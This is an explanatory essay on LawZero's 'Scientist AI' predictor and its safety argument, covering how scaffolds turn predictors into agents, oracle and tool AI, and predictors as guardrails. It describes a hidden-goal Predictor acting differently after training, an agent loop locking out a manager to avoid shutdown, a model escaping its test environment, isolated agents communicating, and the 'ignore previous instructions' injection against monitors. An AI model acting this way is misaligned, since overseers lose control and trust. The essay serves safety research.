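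The result in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors in a neural network often share a cause, and a Predictor that consistently underrated slow psychological harm could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one flaw. If 1% of Predictors in some group had the flaw, R would be at least 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers note that their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors follow directions in which networks commonly vary. They have not measured R for any real network.

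The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. Training does not directly reward Predictors for being dangerous, so there is no reason to expect it to favor dangerous ones. Their rarity before training is not enough to ensure that they stay rare, since accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them because it rewards accuracy. The theorem compares only Predictors with similar penalties, which isolates any extra tendency toward danger.

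Such a tendency could still arise by accident, if the easiest way to become accurate also made a network more dangerous. For example, a network might develop an internal process with its own goal while learning to predict how people scheme. Bengio and colleagues reply that this process would either show up in the system's explanations or distort many answers, which training penalizes. Their argument is less convincing for errors confined to a few critical questions, which would add little to the average penalty. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm.

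The starting probabilities and the data must also be neutral, meaning that no one has chosen them to steer events. And even an honest Predictor has to be safe over a long series of answers, not just one at a time. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.3, below the limit of 0.5 for a single answer. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 3, and a risk of one in 1,000 becomes about one in 50.

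Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar penalties, but failing to find them would not show that R is small. The researchers offer a simpler result for anyone who doubts their limit on C. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the honest posterior, and its safety should approach that of the posterior. But that result doesn't establish how dangerous the system might be before it gets close to the posterior.

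The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It excludes harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through queries or data, several Predictors interacting, and agents that someone builds around a Predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so if an action is harmful but nothing in the data suggests that it is, an honest Predictor will miss the danger and the theorem will not count it.

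LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not an absolute guarantee. It also claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is too strong, because in the toxin example the accurate answer is the dangerous one and the system is safe only because the scaffold withholds it. *AI Safety* (2026) is more cautious and treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and controls on the whole system.

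### Experiments so far

Much of the evidence that the components can work comes from small systems. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited neural networks that generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, as the generator would have to. Researchers had tried this only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate.

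The safety result came with proposed experiments but no measurements from a trained Predictor. One proposal is to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and test whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Another is to ask the system about the same claim as "X is true" and as "someone said X", to check that it distinguishes the two. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale.

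LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment relevant to self-knowledge in existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. They either switched off part of the activity, a technique called dropout, or added random noise. Models from three families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn to tell dropout from noise using examples in the prompt.

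Developers have used dropout during training, and they sometimes add noise when a finished model is in use. A network that can distinguish dropout from noise might be able to detect whether it is in training, even if nothing in the text reveals it.

### How much of a self-model remains

The design removes some kinds of self-knowledge more thoroughly than others. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the same query should always get the same answer. However, when the scaffold queries the Predictor about harm, it may include a history of earlier queries. The scaffold would need something like this history to detect harm that builds up over many answers, but including it gives the Predictor a temporary record of its own past.

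The Predictor also retains an implicit estimate of its own present ability. It has to judge statements such as "the posterior probability of this claim is below 10%", which are definitely true or false and are uncertain only because the Predictor's computing power is limited. To judge one, it in effect estimates how far its own answer might be from the ideal one.

The Scientist AI's knowledge of its own situation has become more important since 2025. That year, Bengio and colleagues suggested leaving the AI out of queries altogether, or telling it to assume that it had no influence. In the later design, the Predictor's language includes a variable for every answer the system might release, and the Predictor has to work out what each one would cause. The researchers accepted this added self-knowledge in return for better forecasts.

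Even if the Predictor treated these answers like any other forecaster's, it might infer that they were its own. The dropout experiment suggests that it could also detect whether it was still in training. A Predictor with no preferences would have no use for this knowledge, but one with a hidden preference could use it to behave well in training and differently afterward. The design's safety therefore depends much more on removing goals than on removing the self-model.

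## How a predictor can become part of an agent

Someone can use a predictor trained without goals to build a system that pursues one. A short program can prompt the predictor for the action a person with a certain goal would take next, carry it out, and then prompt again with the result included. The predictor's weights stay the same and still favor no outcome, but the predictor and the program together steer events toward the goal.

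### A loop that supplies the goal

Suppose a company wants to cut an office building's electricity bill by 20%. It writes a program that can control the heating and lighting, and the program repeats four steps:

1. Write down the goal, the state of the building and everything tried so far.
2. Ask the predictor what a skilled building manager with this goal would do next.
3. Carry out the most probable answer, such as turning down the heating at night.
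4. Read the meter, add the result to the record and start again.

If the tenants turn the heating back up, the program records that too, and the predictor may answer that a manager would lock the thermostats. The system has then found a way around an obstacle, which is what Nate Soares means by wanting, although the predictor has only answered questions about building managers. As with the patients who could reason only when prompted, the drive comes from outside the predictor. The goal is stored in the program's record, and deleting the record removes it.

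This loop imitates a manager, so it will mostly do things a manager might do. In April 2026 Yoshua Bengio described a stronger version to 80,000 Hours, in which the program asks how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal. Choosing the action with the highest probability can produce self-preservation from honest answers. Say the program has an 80% chance of meeting its target if it keeps running and a 40% chance if the facilities manager switches it off, and there is a 20% chance that the manager will. Its overall chance is

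0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

Better insulation might raise this to 0.75. Locking the manager out of the controls would raise it to 0.80, so the program would lock the manager out. Bengio also proposes that the program check whether each action meets a safety goal. This check would prevent the lockout only if the safety goal covered the manager's access.

Asking an AI for even a single plan can be a step toward making it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the best use of the user's resources, including the AI itself. An AI that plans honestly might therefore recommend that the user put it in charge, even if it has no wish to be.

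### When a rating becomes a move

In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues contrasted a chess engine, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which need not prefer anything. A critic objected in an online discussion that someone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. If a person then plays the moves with the best labels, the classifier has become a chess player, although the network has not changed. The critic added that a language model can also be described as "merely" predicting text, so a harmless description of a system is little evidence of how it will behave.

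The chess network that rated moves showed that the objection is right about the combined system. But a rater still differs from a player. Suppose the user announces that they will play the lowest-rated move. A player trying to help the user win would reverse its ratings, but an accurate rater would not change them, because a move's quality doesn't depend on how someone uses the rating.

This matters because agents are dangerous largely when they adapt their outputs to get their way however people respond. A predictor doesn't work against people who use its answers differently or stop using them. This difference offers less protection if people follow the answers mechanically. A company might ask a predictor which control program would make its robot most productive and install the one with the highest rating. That program could pursue its goal in ways no one had checked, with the predictor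 no longer involved.

### Agency in visible code

The Scientist AI's designers accept that a useful system has to make choices, and they want those choices made in code that people can read. In *AI Safety*, the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to make every choice by explicit, audited criteria.

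*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes leaving even less choice to the software. Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if released, as with the nervous bank. The Scientist AI's scaffold then has to release a single forecast, whereas the paper's oracle uses a fixed rule to find a set of answers and reports the set. People would still have to decide how to act on it.

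Readable code lets people see a system's goal, record its decisions and stop it, but it doesn't let them foresee everything the system will do. For example, a one-line instruction to choose the action most likely to cut the electricity bill doesn't mention the facilities manager, but the system could still propose locking the manager out, depending on what information the predictor has about the building. Auditors would therefore have to check the proposed actions as well as the code.

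The Predictor could do some of this checking. But a program that searches hard for effective actions may also find harmful ones that the check wrongly passes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent could exploit any imperfect check in this way. He proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, so that developers can train it not to favor actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably.

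Bengio said the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety result could be extended to such an agent, but the mid-2026 paper leaves safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work. It warns that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure toward hidden goals that the design is meant to exclude. A company selling such an agent would have an obvious reason to train it that way, because the results would show which actions had worked.

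### Where the guarantee ends

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft from 2026, argues that the reasons for thinking the Scientist AI has no goals apply only to a predictor without a scaffold. Whether someone adds a scaffold is a question of governance that no theorem about training can settle.

The draft presents the remark that scaffolding can easily make a system goal-directed as an admission about the Scientist AI, but Fornasiere and colleagues made that remark about language models. The draft also misstates the scope of the mid-2026 theorem, which covers a Predictor inside a scaffold that releases or withholds answers, but not a scaffold that pursues a goal.

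The draft's main point is still correct, but how much it matters depends on which danger is being considered. A predictor without unintended goals is a real improvement if the worry is that training will produce such goals, because someone has to decide to build the loop and write down its goal. The improvement is small if people deliberately build a dangerous agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, and that this would be just as dangerous.

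A better predictor would also make such an agent more capable. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes this argument about language models that plan well but don't act. These models may be harmless by themselves, but they speed up progress once agents exist, because the planning ability is already available.

### Oracles and tools

Researchers were debating these problems long before anyone proposed the Scientist AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions, and found that even this would be hard to control. A very capable oracle with flawed goals could pursue them through its answers.

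*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, gives an argument that every oracle must have a goal. Few of the beliefs an oracle could hold are correct, so it needs a process to select the correct ones, and that process has correct beliefs as its goal. But this goal is dangerous mainly when a system can make a belief correct by changing the world, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes it to fail.

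*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to keep an oracle from manipulating its users. The first is a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when no one reads its answer. For example, a machine might hide 1% of the answers at random and later score them against what happened. When people do read an answer, the score is fixed in advance, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. The second design limits how much information an answer can convey. An oracle that picks from a list of 1,000 options transmits only about ten bits, far too few for a persuasive argument.

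Both designs address what an oracle might do through its answers, but neither controls software that acts on them. By 2026 developers were routinely giving models internet access and letting them run code. Confining an AI to answering questions has become a commercial decision as well as a technical problem.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a "tool AI" that would work out which action best served a purpose and show it to the user, as Google Maps shows a route. The user would then decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, replied that a driver can judge a route by its travel time, but a plan to cure a disease might have too many effects for anyone to inspect. The tool would have to select which effects to report, and to do that well it would need a model of what the user cared about.

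The wording of an answer can also do harm. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* describes an imaginary medical system that chooses a report so terrifying that it drives the patient to suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A commenter responds that such a system is still closer to an agent, and that a tool would tend to separate finding the answer from deciding how to present it. The Scientist AI's Predictor goes further by giving only a probability, but any explanations the system shows users would again involve a choice of words.

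The spread of agents supports Yudkowsky's point about inspection. No one could have followed every step of the agents' work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A computer could check that proof, but it can't check most plans for acting in the outside world in the same way.

### Pressure toward agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. An agent can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to make, and it doesn't have to wait for a person. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and an AI needs two seconds for each. It can finish alone in about 33 minutes, but if a person takes a minute to approve each step, the task takes about 17 hours.

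The economic part of this prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI until recently was that the world wants agents and the Scientist AI isn't one.

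The claim about intelligence is less certain. The supplement argues that AIs become more driven as they are trained to be more effective, and cites an OpenAI model, o1, that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But the success of agents shows that acting is useful, not that a predictor with the same resources would be worse at judging whether a claim is true.

In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could instead come from a large collection of services. One service might design circuits, another might test them, and another might develop new services. Each would have a limited task, so the collection could be very capable without containing a single agent with long-term goals. Drexler still took the dangers of agents seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

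By 2026 many AI products combined models, tools and checking programs in roughly the way Drexler described. But giving each agent a limited task has not always kept its behavior within limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A collection of services would need barriers between its parts as well as limits on each one.

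### Answering scientific questions

A predictor could be useful without choosing actions. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio suggested using the Scientist AI to generate scientific hypotheses and to judge whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

In science, the Predictor might estimate whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a spacecraft will reach orbit. It would have to combine evidence from many sources and stay well calibrated on claims unlike those it learned from. It wouldn't need to remember earlier questions or decide what to ask next.

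Researchers who use these estimates still form a loop with the Predictor, because they ask a question, run an experiment and return with the results. But the goal is theirs, and they can drop it or refuse an experiment. If a laboratory let software choose the experiments and robots carry them out, the Predictor would become part of an agent without any change to the network.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it might be enough, for a public version to be safe, to let users ask only about facts and to bar questions about how agents would behave. The second limit would block the question of what a building manager would do next. But "locking the thermostats will cut the bill by 20%" is a factual claim about a building, so a program could still compare actions by their predicted results. The designers would also have another copy of the system estimate the harm from answering. To catch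 a loop, that copy would probably have to look at a user's questions together, because each could be harmless by itself.

### Judging another system's actions

The Predictor has less to do as a guardrail, because another system proposes the actions and the Predictor only estimates their harm. But its estimates must also be reliable for unusual actions, since a capable agent may propose some that few people would think of. A guardrail that is well calibrated on ordinary actions could still miss the danger in these.

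Bengio told 80,000 Hours that existing small monitors may not understand what a more capable agent is doing, and that large language models used as monitors may not be honest. A Predictor trained differently from the agent might avoid some of the agent's failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why this is valuable. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail under the same conditions, ten are no better than one. But a Predictor that learned from much the same text as the agent could share some of its blind spots.

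An agent might also try to influence the guardrail with text such as "ignore previous instructions". Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to help, because the Predictor would receive this text as a record of what the agent wrote rather than as a command. They acknowledge that attacks on the training data or on the contextualization step could still succeed.

The guardrail also has to handle disagreement between plausible theories. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* describes an earlier proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use the most cautious plausible theory. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, under which an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 40% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 2.6%, which might be acceptable. A guardrail that counts the third theory as plausible would use 40% and block the action. This method's mathematical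 guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers, and no one can confirm that for a system that works in the open world.

The protection a Predictor gives depends partly on rules outside it, such as what happens after it blocks an action. If the agent can revise its plan and try again, and each harmful version has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is about 63%. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting attempts or by sending blocked plans to a person. They would also need a safe fallback, because stopping halfway through a task can be dangerous.

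Operators must also be willing to pay for the guardrail and leave it on. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that building a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing needed, though he thinks a specialized guardrail could need less. Dung and Mai call such costs a "safety tax" and note that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. The guardrail's performance is also unproven. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

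People who want an agent can build one around a predictor, so preventing this depends even more on rules. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to the Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated. These restrictions would be very hard to enforce if the Predictor's weights were stolen or published, since anyone with enough computing power could then run it in their own loop. Bengio also wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely and not to use it to dominate one another.
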